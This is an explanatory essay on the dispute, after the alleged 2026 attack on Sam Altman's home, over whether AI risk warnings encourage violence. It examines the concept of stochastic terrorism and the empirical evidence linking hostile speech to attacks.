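# Should AI alignment researchers weigh how readers may misuse their warnings?

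## What is the dispute about, and what set it off?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. They work at the companies that build the most capable models, at universities and at nonprofit institutes. Most of their publications are technical and not alarming, but in some they warn that advanced AI could do serious harm, up to human extinction. Since April 2026, officials, executives, journalists and activists have argued about whether people who publish such warnings should weigh what readers may do with them.

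That month, a man allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Police say he was carrying a text about humanity's "impending extinction" through AI. Critics blamed warnings of this kind. People who had issued them replied that a true warning does not become wrong because someone misuses it.

### Four kinds of statement

A risk claim is a published finding, forecast or argument that AI may cause serious harm. In the public dispute, people use "warning" for much more than risk claims, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of statement.

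A measured finding reports what somebody observed when testing a system. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its unreleased model Mythos could find security holes in software and in many cases exploit them. The journalist Robert Wright writes in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026) that the model had found holes in all major operating systems and browsers, and that Anthropic was sharing it with companies such as Microsoft and Apple so that they could patch their products. This finding concerns what a model can do rather than what it is inclined to do, but it is still a risk claim, and others can check it by repeating the test.

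A forecast is a claim about what will happen if certain conditions hold. The best-known example is the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is an AI far more capable than people. Nobody can confirm such a claim by experiment beforehand, so a reader has to judge it by the argument behind it.

A few days before the attack, *The New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman. According to Wright, a former member of OpenAI's board accused him in it of deceiving people with little concern for the consequences. This accusation is about Altman himself, so whether it is true doesn't depend on what AI turns out to do.

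Stop AI, an activist group founded in 2024, wants a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence. It repeated the demand in a statement that a forum user reposted together with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Justifying a call to action like this requires a forecast and a view of what would work and what is permissible.

Only the finding and the forecast are risk claims in the strict sense. Accusations and calls to action often rely on them, but a person can fully accept the forecast and still reject every accusation and proposed remedy.

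Framing is the choice of wording, emphasis, context and suggested response with which someone presents a finding. Brad Gerstner and Wright, for example, framed Anthropic's report of the Mythos result in opposite ways. Gerstner, an investor whose firm holds stakes worth billions in Anthropic and OpenAI, praised Anthropic's caution on the podcast *All-In* and took it as evidence that the company had not needed government "to hold their hand". Wright saw a narrow escape and asked why the next such decision should rest with whoever happens to be running the company.

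Misusing a risk claim means using it in a way that harms other people or the reader and that the claim does not justify. Someone who attacks an executive because he expects extinction is misusing the forecast, which includes no claim about whether violence is permissible or would help. Some critics of the warnings disagree and hold that anyone who sincerely believed the forecast would have to endorse violence.

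### The lockdown, the attack and the court case

On Friday 21 November 2025, before the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their office. An internal message quoted by WIRED warned that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Shortly before eleven that morning, somebody had called the police about a man allegedly making threats near the company's offices. A senior member of OpenAI's security team later wrote that there was no indication of an active threat. The man was a co-founder of Stop AI, and callers told police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people", as Sharon Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). No attack followed, but the man disappeared and was still missing in July 2026.

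Stop AI said in the reposted statement that the co-founder had assaulted another member earlier that week for refusing him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. It said it had expelled him, told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and alerted security staff at the large AI companies. The statement ended with a promise never to pause and to win. In a small, early dispute about framing, a reader on the forum objected that this was a bad line to publish on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety.

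Both founders of Stop AI had earlier been involved in PauseAI, a movement founded in the Netherlands in 2023 that seeks to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had "kicked them out" because they wanted protests that broke the law. This history is relevant to what came later because commentators often treat the campaigners as a single group.

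Some writers blamed the rhetoric at once. Techdirt made the charge in its headline, *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* ("doomer" is the critics' word for people who think AI may well end humanity). The magazine City Journal argued that the activist fringe had given a disaffected man a moral rationale for violence, though it credited Stop AI with warning the police. The accusation was in print months before the attack on Altman's house.

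Authorities allege that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at Altman's San Francisco home and set an exterior gate alight. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him that morning. No one was hurt in either incident, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

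*Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026), HSToday's reprint of the federal prosecutors' announcement, describes a document that the accused was carrying. Its first part, titled "Your Last Warning", argued for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. If the description is right, the document combined a call to murder with a forecast that many researchers have made in some form. The campaign groups the accused had been in touch with say they forbid such calls.

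California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. The state charges carry 19 years to life. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to twenty years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The Associated Press quoted Craig Missakian, the United States Attorney, as saying that authorities "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". In the full announcement, that sentence begins with a condition that the quotation omits: the evidence must show that the accused meant to change public policy or to coerce officials.

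He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). His public defender attributes his actions to a mental health crisis. She had earlier called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026).

The preliminary hearing in the case, at which a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, was scheduled for 15 May, according to Courthouse News. The defence asked for more time, and on 8 July the court set the hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had tested the allegations at the time of that report. The outcome of the August hearing is unclear as of early December 2026.

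It is also unclear whether he acted alone. Maxwell reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) that in June San Francisco police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf two days before the attack, and were considering whether she had helped him. Much of the later commentary assumes that he was a lone reader pushed to violence by published writing, an assumption that would need revising if he had help.

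### Two incidents that do not belong to the same story

Press coverage often grouped two shootings with the attack. In one, early on Sunday 12 April, someone fired shots near Altman's home, and police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, counted this as a second attack on the house but said it was unclear whether the pair had targeted Altman. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection with Altman and that nothing indicated his home was the target. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that reply in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* and declined to comment further on the shooting until more was known.

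Earlier in April somebody had fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis city councilman who supported a local data centre, and had left a note reading "No data centers". The note plainly ties the attack to AI, but not to extinction. Residents who oppose data centres complain of power bills and noise. By mid-April police had released nothing about a suspect or a motive, according to *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. It also cites a Princeton group's count of at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Those cases are evidence of anger at AI in general, but reveal little about what alignment researchers write. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported no clear trend of AI-related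 violence at that point.

That leaves one alleged attack and one reported threat in which fear of extinction plausibly played some part. These cases raise the question of whether warnings contribute to violence, but two are far too few to answer it.

### The accusations

Altman responded within hours. In a blog post quoted by the Associated Press, he called fear and anxiety about AI justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Readers have taken this as a rebuke to those who predict catastrophe. But according to Wright, his one specific complaint was about the *New Yorker* article, which he called "incendiary", and he wondered whether the attack showed "the power of words and narratives". He was objecting to journalism that accused a named person, and the merit of that journalism doesn't depend on whether AI systems are dangerous.

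Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, criticized the forecast itself. He wrote on X that doomers should look seriously at what they had "helped incite", and in another post he called the attack "the logical outcome" of the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title, which he slightly misquoted. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, spoke more generally of "incendiary rhetoric" about AI and its effects on society. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in an interview that some of the talk was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences". Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* replied that AI executives had themselves spent years telling Congress how frightening their products were, and Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* also asked who had made the debate so heated in the first place.

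The most developed version of the charge comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter against what she calls AI panic. She read messages that the accused had posted online and concluded that rhetoric about existential risk had shaped his radicalisation over a long period. She does not claim that anyone told him to act, but she told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence". If she is right, condemning violence in a warning would do little to prevent this. But her claim is causal, and one man's messages cannot show what he would have done had he never read such rhetoric.

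How far others went is harder to establish. Mowshowitz lists a post by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among implicit calls for violence, or for jailing opponents over crimes they did not commit. But he links to the post without quoting it, and an opponent's summary is weak evidence of exactly what legal or moral responsibility Andreessen meant to assign. Wright argues that speakers are not morally responsible when their words provoke acts they never espoused, and that holding them legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. He still thinks it fair, even healthy, to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely.

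### The replies

The groups that warn about AI condemned the attack without reservation. On the day of the attack, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

Commentators were calling the suspect a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He held no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. Goldman found that one of his messages, from December 2025, said it was "time to actually act", which could equally mean signing a petition or committing a crime. Stop AI said that he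 joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

These are the groups' own accounts, and both groups had an interest in distancing themselves from him. But the details are specific enough for investigators to check, and the accounts agree that he was at the edge of both organisations and that both discouraged talk of violence. PauseAI also concluded that peaceful movements make violence less likely because they give frightened people something lawful to do and someone to urge restraint. That may well be true, but PauseAI's statement does not demonstrate it.

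Other replies addressed the reasoning behind the accusation. Soares rejected the idea that talking about extinction amounts to incitement, arguing that high stakes do not turn a bad strategy into a good one. Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) prompted a long argument among readers about whether terrorism ever achieves its goals. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

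Of those who replied, Agustín Covarrubias conceded the most. He co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He thought it was wrong to blame the safety community, but said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and that preventing this "needs to be an active, ongoing effort".

### Three positions

One possible response is to tone the warnings down, as Altman's appeal suggests. Some critics would go much further. The commentator Shoshana Weissmann wrote that people who promote the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to the violence and had to stop. Mowshowitz objects that this kind of demand is made without regard to whether the idea is true. If it is true, staying silent could do great harm.

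Another response is to change nothing. PauseAI comes closest to this. In its statement, it promises to keep condemning violence and moderating its forums, but offers no change in what it says about AI. The argument for this response is that the attacker is responsible and the existing precautions are reasonable. Mowshowitz, who shares much of PauseAI's alarm, was not persuaded. He thinks campaigners should look hard at how they talk when someone violent echoes their rhetoric.

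The remaining position is that researchers should keep their findings but change how they frame them. Covarrubias leans towards it, as does Wright when he suggests that conscientious people can refine their messages once they understand the effects. PauseAI US was already doing this to a modest extent before the attack. Its statement after the 2025 lockdown, reposted with the WIRED report, says that it vets protest signs and turns some away if a word or an image, such as blood, could suggest violence even by accident. A sign can drop such an image without losing its message, but it is less obvious what to do for a researcher who believes, after long study, that everyone is likely to die. That claim is alarming in any wording, and a version mild enough to alarm nobody would no longer report what the researcher believes.

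## What is stochastic terrorism, and do warnings about AI fit the concept?

Critics have used the term "stochastic terrorism" since 2011 for speech of the kind Weiss-Blatt describes. It means public speech that is said to make violence by some unknown listener statistically more likely, without ordering it. Whether warnings about AI fit the concept depends a good deal on the definition, since the main definitions differ on whether the speaker must intend harm and whether the speech must be false.

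### From insurance to accusation

The phrase "stochastic terrorism" comes from insurance. In 2002 the risk analyst Gordon Woo proposed a "stochastic terrorism model" to help insurers estimate future losses from attacks, much as they already did for natural catastrophes. Stochastic events are individually random but follow a pattern in large numbers. Woo was not blaming anyone for their public statements, and *Stochastic terrorism* (Angove, 2024) calls his use of the phrase cursory and not clearly defined.

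The accusation dates from 2011, when a blogger writing as G2geek published a post on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, shortly after the shooting of the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords. The post defined stochastic terrorism as using mass communications to stir up lone actors, people who carry out political violence without direction from a group. Their acts would be "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". In this version the stochastic terrorist is the communicator rather than the attacker. The post compared Osama bin Laden's methods with those of three Fox News presenters. Angove finds the post polemical but says it has largely shaped the concept since.

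Three years later, G2geek's *Stochastic Terrorism* (2014) defended the idea with an invented case. A spokesman for al-Qaeda emails 1,000 followers a link to a video that encourages each viewer to kill one person. Three hundred watch it, and thirty commit murder. G2geek then gradually alters the case. The video moves to YouTube, where 300,000 people see it. The instruction to kill becomes a remark about a duty to "destroy the infidels". Finally, the spokesman becomes an American demagogue with a national radio or television programme, and the number of victims falls to about a dozen.

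G2geek's example changes in essential ways between the first step and the last, although G2geek thinks it doesn't. In the original case, one viewer in ten kills after watching a man tell him to, and nobody would attribute that to chance. With an audience of 300,000, the same thirty killers are one viewer in ten thousand, and a group that large probably includes some people who would have turned violent anyway. By the last step, the speaker no longer tells anyone to kill. The suspicion that he caused the killings may well be right, but it needs separate evidence.

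The same post added the words "deliberate or reckless" to the definition, which suggests that G2geek had noticed how many speakers the first version covered. Another Daily Kos post, *A threatening "Mother's Day" video aimed at women calling for gun reforms* (2014), complained that people did not seem to agree on what the phrase meant, and recommended talking about intimidation and implied threats instead.

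The criminologists Mark Hamm and Ramón Spaaij adopted G2geek's definition almost word for word in their 2017 book on lone-actor terrorism. Molly Amman, a retired FBI profiler, and the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy then wrote the most detailed account of how the process is supposed to work, starting with an article in 2021. G2geek had used the term for political demagoguery, but Amman and Meloy (2024), in *Incitement to Violence and Stochastic Terrorism*, use it for an unpredicted act of targeted violence that stems from such demagoguery.

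### Originator, amplifier and receiver

Amman and Meloy's model of stochastic terrorism has three roles. The originator is a public figure or organisation with a large audience, who speaks with hostility about a person or group and presents this as a service to society. Amplifiers, meaning news outlets and social media users, repeat the message until it spreads widely. The receiver, a stranger to the originator, absorbs the message and adds fears of his own. At some unpredictable moment he reaches what *Stochastic Terrorism and the Authoritarian Mindset* (Amman and Meloy, 2025) calls a tipping point, after which he believes that violence is justified and necessary to prevent an imminent, existential harm.

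The chapter opens with Henry II of England, who in 1170 raged about the Archbishop of Canterbury in front of his household. Four knights then went to Canterbury and killed the archbishop. The example is memorable but not very typical, since the king was talking to people who depended on him and had every reason to please him. Amman and Meloy's modern cases, such as the assassination of Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, involve something closer to the mass audience that the model describes.

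Amman and Meloy also list the techniques that originators use. An originator can state contestable claims as undeniable facts, hint at something while remaining free to disown it, tell receivers that the harm will reach them personally and, above all, tell them that time is running out. Under this pressure, a receiver may see an attack as self-defence. But political leaders routinely use the same techniques for harmless purposes, they point out, so finding them in a speech proves little.

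Amman and Meloy's model does not require intent. The originator may hope for violence or be entirely naive about it, and the harm he attributes to his target may be "perceived or actual". Taken literally, this means that someone who accurately describes a real danger from AI, with no wish to hurt anyone, can still be an originator. Amman and Meloy stress, however, that the term has no legal meaning and that such a speaker would typically lack the guilty mind that criminal liability requires.

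### Byron Williams and Floyd Corkins

The case of Byron Williams fits the model well. In 2010 he set out to kill people at the Tides Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union in San Francisco, and got into a shootout with highway police on the way. According to Hamm and Spaaij, whose account Angove summarises, Williams avidly watched Glenn Beck's Fox News programme and named Beck as his "primary source" for some of his beliefs about these organisations. Beck had attacked the Tides Foundation 29 times in the preceding eighteen months. G2geek adds that two of those attacks came in the week before the attempt and that Williams called Beck his "schoolteacher". A jury convicted Williams in 2014, and he was sentenced to 401 years in prison. G2geek wanted the next broadcaster like Beck to be imprisoned too.

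It is hard to explain why Williams picked the Tides Foundation without mentioning the broadcasts. But the case doesn't establish whether he would have attacked somebody else, or nobody, without them.

In 2012, Floyd Corkins, whom Angove describes as a gay rights activist, attempted a mass killing at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian organisation. He chose it because the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups, had listed it as an anti-gay group and marked its headquarters on a "Hate Map". He planned to smear his victims with sandwiches from Chick-fil-A, a restaurant chain whose chief executive opposed same-sex marriage. The Family Research Council afterwards called the Center reckless.

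Hamm and Spaaij present this, too, as a case of stochastic terrorism. It has the same structure, in that an organisation with a wide audience condemns a target and a stranger attacks it. Hamm and Spaaij neither endorse nor reject the charge of recklessness, and they describe Corkins's plan as similar in kind to the peaceful protests. Angove objects that on this reading anybody who accurately calls a group hateful risks becoming a terrorist, because somebody may always act on the description. Nobody could then safely use the label even for the groups that most deserve it.

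One way to exclude many innocent speakers would be to require intent. Angove considers a "soft" version of this requirement, taken from the terrorism scholar Richard Jackson, under which people intend any outcome they can be reasonably sure of. But this is hard to apply to someone who never mentions violence and is far removed from it, and G2geek's main point was that such speakers can plausibly deny intent.

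### Does it matter whether the warning is true?

Angove's preferred solution is to look at the content of the speech. He proposes that an act counts as stochastic terrorism only if what inspired it involves "false or misleading demonisation of the attack's target". He uses "demonise" to mean portraying someone as a grave threat, rightly or wrongly. False demonisation is not enough by itself to make a speaker responsible.

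He illustrates the condition with left-wing groups that agitated against rich industrialists in the 1970s and 1980s. If they truthfully said that the owners exploited their workers, and someone then attacked an owner, he thinks their speech was not inflammatory, but it would have been if they had claimed that factory bosses were beheading workers for small offences, or were animals rather than people. He wants the condition to protect whistle-blowers who report war crimes, and scientists who report the threat that certain organisations pose to a habitable earth. A researcher who reports a real danger from AI companies is in much the same position as those scientists.

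The condition is less useful for settling arguments. It clears the Southern Poverty Law Center if the Family Research Council really was a hate group, but the Council's supporters deny that it was and could use the same condition to find the Center guilty. Angove foresees the question of who decides what is true. He answers that his aim is theoretical, so he does not need a definition that officials could apply, and that people can in practice recognise deceitful rhetoric, just as they can tell when a salesman is cheating them. That seems fair for claims about beheadings, but deceit is harder to recognise in forecasts.

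In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Humanity's survival to 2036 would not show that an estimate of, say, 15% had been false, because anyone who held it would have thought survival much more likely than extinction. People who must decide now whether such a statement is irresponsible also cannot wait ten years for the outcome.

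One test of a forecast is whether it misleads people, as it does if the forecaster claims more confidence than he has or presents a personal guess as a measurement. Hubinger gave his figure as a personal estimate. Angove leans toward this test when he says that the falsehoods he has in mind are not ones that people utter by mistake. But the test depends on the speaker's state of mind, and part of the truth condition's appeal was that it might remove the need to consider intent. Many people who spread racist conspiracy theories also sincerely believe them, so sincerity can't be enough. The speaker must also have had decent reasons and made some effort to check them. Other experts can judge this, though they won't always agree. A conscientious researcher can usefully apply this test to his own work, but it is a much weaker basis for calling someone else a terrorist.

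### The case against the concept

Ben Burgis writes in *On Stochastic Terrorism and Speech as Violence* (Jacobin, 2024) that he has never seen anyone apply the theory consistently. People blame rhetoric they dislike for violence against its targets, but become properly sceptical about cause and effect when the rhetoric comes from their own side. His example is J. D. Vance, who blamed the Biden campaign for the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, although early indications were that the gunman was a Republican. Burgis also thinks the theory endangers free speech by blurring the line between speech and violence.

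The term "stochastic terrorism" began as a progressive's charge against Fox News. After the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Townhall's *Stochastic Terrorism, Hate Speech and the First Amendment* applied it to people who call prominent figures on the right Nazis or existential threats. Duck of Minerva's *On religious dialogue and "stochastic terrorism"*, which discusses the left-wing politician Zohran Mamdani's criticism of Israel, predicts that progressives would denounce a right-wing politician in a comparable position. It adds that the term implies that a speaker both caused the violence and is to blame for it, and reports no convincing studies of the causal claim.

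Williams named his source, but some accusers cannot show that the attacker even heard the speaker, and without that they have no case. After a man attacked Paul Pelosi, the husband of the politician Nancy Pelosi, a science magazine carried an article linking the attack to a journalist's appearance on Tucker Carlson's television programme. The journalist replied in City Journal's *The Stochastic Terror Lie* that there was no evidence the attacker had ever watched it. He was defending himself, so his wider claim that the concept makes evidence irrelevant deserves some scepticism.

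The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the term more generally in his essay *Against "Stochastic Terrorism"*. *Dismantling "Stochastic Terrorism"*, a partial reply, agrees with him that the term doesn't work when people use it to claim that mainstream debate caused isolated crimes.

The idea is also hard to test. An attack after the speech counts as confirmation, but the absence of one doesn't count against the idea, because individual attacks are supposed to be unpredictable. Amman and Meloy make this worse by requiring that violence has already happened, so speech that nobody acts on never counts as a failed prediction. To test the idea, researchers would have to predict how much more violence to expect and over what period, and compare audiences who heard the speech with similar ones who did not. They could do that in principle, but commentators who make the accusation after a single attack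 usually haven't.

*Replying to Burgis about Stochastic Terrorism* (Vogel, 2024) defends the concept but applies it to the combined effect of many speakers. Vogel, an anti-fascist researcher who disclaims expertise on the subject, compares them to friends who keep adding logs to a fire under a pot of popcorn. Eventually the corn pops, but no particular log made it pop. Vogel argues that speakers likewise create an environment that encourages violence together, and that it makes no sense to call any one of them a stochastic terrorist. To the objection that people use the term inconsistently, Vogel replies that they also use "rationality" inconsistently in politics, and nobody proposes to abandon that word.

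The second reply, that partisan use discredits the users more than the idea, is a good one. The popcorn comparison is a bigger problem for Vogel's account than he admits. His main example is the man who attacked a mosque in Quebec City in 2017. The man had looked up a conservative commentator's Twitter account 93 times in the month before, but told police that then-Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's message welcoming refugees had set him off. Vogel therefore counts Trudeau's message as part of the network of speech behind the attack. This may describe the causes accurately, but a concept that covers both the welcome and the hatred doesn't show who did wrong. Vogel also restricts the concept to violence against vulnerable groups. On his version, then, nobody could accuse an individual AI researcher of stochastic terrorism, and attacks on wealthy executives would not count at all.

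*Dismantling "Stochastic Terrorism"* proposes dropping the jargon and concentrating on people who openly endorse violence or deny a group's right to exist. It argues that employers and other private bodies should shun these people and that the state should leave them alone. This approach is clearer, but it gives up the distinctive claim that speech can be dangerous even if it never mentions violence, and critics of AI warnings need that claim.

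### Applying the criteria to statements about AI

Measured findings, forecasts, accusations and calls to action about AI can all reach a mass audience, and each has now been followed by at least one alleged attack. Those criteria therefore don't distinguish between the four kinds of statement, but the remaining ones do.

| Statement | Does it portray someone as a grave threat? | Does it describe an urgent, existential danger? | Can anyone show now that it is false? |
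|---|---|---|---|
| Measured finding | Rarely, since it concerns a system | Sometimes | Usually, by repeating the test |
| Forecast of extinction | Only by implication | Yes | No, though it can be misleading |
| Accusation | Yes | Only in combination with a forecast | Often, if it concerns past conduct |
| Call to action | Often | Usually | Only the claims it rests on |

Reports of measured findings fit the concept least. Anthropic's report that Mythos could exploit security holes described software, so a reader would have to decide for themselves whom to blame and why to harm them.

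A forecast of extinction matches one part of the model almost perfectly. Amman and Meloy's receiver acts because he believes that an existential harm is imminent, and here the speaker plainly tells him it is. But the forecast lacks hostility towards a target. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does refer to whoever builds it, and a frightened reader can easily name them. Still, the truth of the claim doesn't depend on the builders' character, so it doesn't demonise anyone in particular.

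Accusations, unlike forecasts, can amount to demonisation. Franzen reports that when Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said both companies were "gambling with our lives". This is demonisation in Angove's neutral sense, because it portrays the two companies as a grave threat to everyone. Whether it is wrongful demonisation depends on whether it is true, which depends on the disputed forecast. "Gambling" is a fair word if Hubinger's estimate is reasonable, but badly misleading if the real risk is negligible. The accusation that Altman deceived people is different, because witnesses and documents can confirm or refute it.

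Stochastic terrorism covers speech that leaves the violence unsaid, so a call to kill executives, like the one in the document that police say the accused was carrying, is too explicit to fit the concept. Most calls to action from people worried about AI specify something other than violence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* distinguishes a call for a law, which people can foresee and avoid breaking, from a call for individual outbursts of violence. A reader who accepts the essay therefore has a lawful goal. A slogan that the companies must be stopped before it is too late, with no indication of how, is much closer to the rhetoric that Amman and Meloy describe.

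The closest match therefore combines a forecast of imminent extinction, an accusation against named people, and an urgent demand that does not specify the means. These elements can come from different speakers. In one paragraph of a column arguing that readers should not worry, Franzen recounts Coxon's accusation, Hubinger's estimate, and a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that AI could take over the internet within a year. Readers of that paragraph see the danger alongside the people blamed for it, although the forecast and the accusation came from different men. Amman and Meloy's amplifiers can combine statements in this way without adding any of their own.

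That leaves intent and recklessness. Zvi Mowshowitz says that the great majority of prominent people who warn of extinction have for years condemned all violence outside the law. Those condemnations are specific, so they don't fit the plausible deniability G2geek describes, which relies on vagueness. Recklessness is harder to dismiss. G2geek thought Beck more culpable the second time because another of his fans had already shot five police officers. By that reasoning, the April attack put everyone who warns about AI on notice, and each new warning would be reckless however carefully its author had checked it. But recklessness ordinarily means taking a risk without adequate justification. A sound warning that might help prevent a catastrophe has a strong justification, and the risk to weigh against it depends on how much such speech adds to the danger of violence.

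## Does alarming speech make violence more likely?

Alarming speech does make violence more likely in some settings. Economists have good evidence that hostile broadcasts and posts increased attacks on people the speakers singled out as enemies. The evidence is much weaker for speech that more closely resembles a warning about a technology.

### Radio in Rwanda

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority. The effect of these broadcasts is hard to measure because people who tuned in may already have been more willing to kill. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott used the country's hilly terrain to address this problem. *Don't believe in propaganda?* (Blattman, 2010) explains that the hills blocked the line of sight between the transmitters and some villages. Similar villages therefore differed in whether they could receive the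 station, for reasons that had little to do with local politics.

In the early draft that Blattman described, full radio coverage raised violence by civilians by 65% and organised violence by 77%, compared with no coverage. Four years later, in *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or roughly a tenth of the overall violence. He also estimated that the broadcasts caused more militia violence indirectly, by spreading to neighbouring villages, than directly in the villages with reception.

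Critics object that people in villages within radio range may not have listened, and that only someone who knows Rwandans' listening habits can judge how well range stands in for listening. The political scientist Scott Straus argued that the messages mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* includes the reply that this is plausible and that Yanagizawa-Drott's method cannot disprove it. The method measures what the radio added in Rwanda in 1994, where militias were already killing people, so it can't predict what the same words would do in a country at peace.

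RTLM's broadcasts have very little in common with a warning about AI. In a 2012 version of the paper, Yanagizawa-Drott described them as calls for the extermination of the Tutsi. He also thought radio could increase violence by helping people coordinate, since joining a massacre is easier for someone who expects the neighbours to join too. A lone attacker who targets an executive does not need to expect that others will join.

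### Facebook posts and attacks on refugees

Posts on a political party's Facebook page are closer to ordinary public argument. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 incidents against refugees in Germany between January 2015 and February 2017. Most were damage to refugee homes, but 534 were assaults and 225 were arson. They counted the weekly posts about refugees on the page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party, and estimated the share of residents in each of 4,466 municipalities who were active on that page. They then checked whether, in weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in municipalities where more residents used the page.

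Attacks rose more in places with a larger share of AfD page users. Müller and Schwarz illustrate the size of the effect with Bochum and Hannover, two cities where that share was quite different. A busy week had about 123 more posts about refugees than a quiet one. That increase, combined with the difference in exposure between the two cities, was associated with additional attacks equal to 35% of the average rate.

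Müller and Schwarz tested whether the extra attacks happened only because AfD users live in places where people react more violently to the news. They looked at weeks when Facebook broke down across Germany and at hundreds of local internet failures, which cut people off from the posts without changing what they thought of refugees. The extra attacks disappeared during these outages. Posts on the same page about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees.

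The economist Tyler Cowen had criticized an earlier draft in *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (Marginal Revolution, 2018). That draft measured general Facebook use by activity on the page of Nutella, the chocolate spread, and Cowen pointed out that the draft could verify only 21,915 German interactions with the page. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that nobody had better municipal data and that the proxy was valid. The 2019 version uses Nutella only as a supplementary check, so Cowen's criticism applies much less to it.

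Another of Cowen's objections has held up better. Even if outages prevent attacks, that may be because people use Facebook to organise violence, as they once might have used the telephone, and not because they pick up hatred from it. Müller and Schwarz themselves say that social media spreads hostility that has other causes, and that it does not create crimes "out of thin air". Cowen also thought the most relevant figure was one the researchers gave to the *New York Times*, that the effect accounted for a tenth of all anti-refugee violence.

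A German law that came into force in 2018 threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023) found that refugee-related tweets by far-right users became about 4% less toxic, as scored by a standard algorithm. Anti-refugee incidents also fell more where the AfD had more Facebook followers, by 0.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in followers. This result assumes that places with more AfD followers would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest of the country. The trends were similar before the law, which supports this assumption, but no one can check whether they would have stayed similar without it.

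The AfD's posts differ greatly from AI warnings. They concerned a group of people whom many of the page's users already disliked and could find nearby, whereas a forecast about AI concerns machines. But Müller and Schwarz counted posts by topic and did not separate hateful ones from merely alarming ones, so their result can't show that hatred alone caused the effect. The published version, *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), reports that right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports. This makes hostility the more likely cause but doesn't rule out alarm.

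### Milder words

Nathan Kalmoe tested much gentler language in *Fueling the Fire* (2014). In US survey experiments, he randomly gave people political messages with mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, or similar messages without them, then asked about their support for political violence. The metaphors increased support among people with aggressive personalities, not among everyone.

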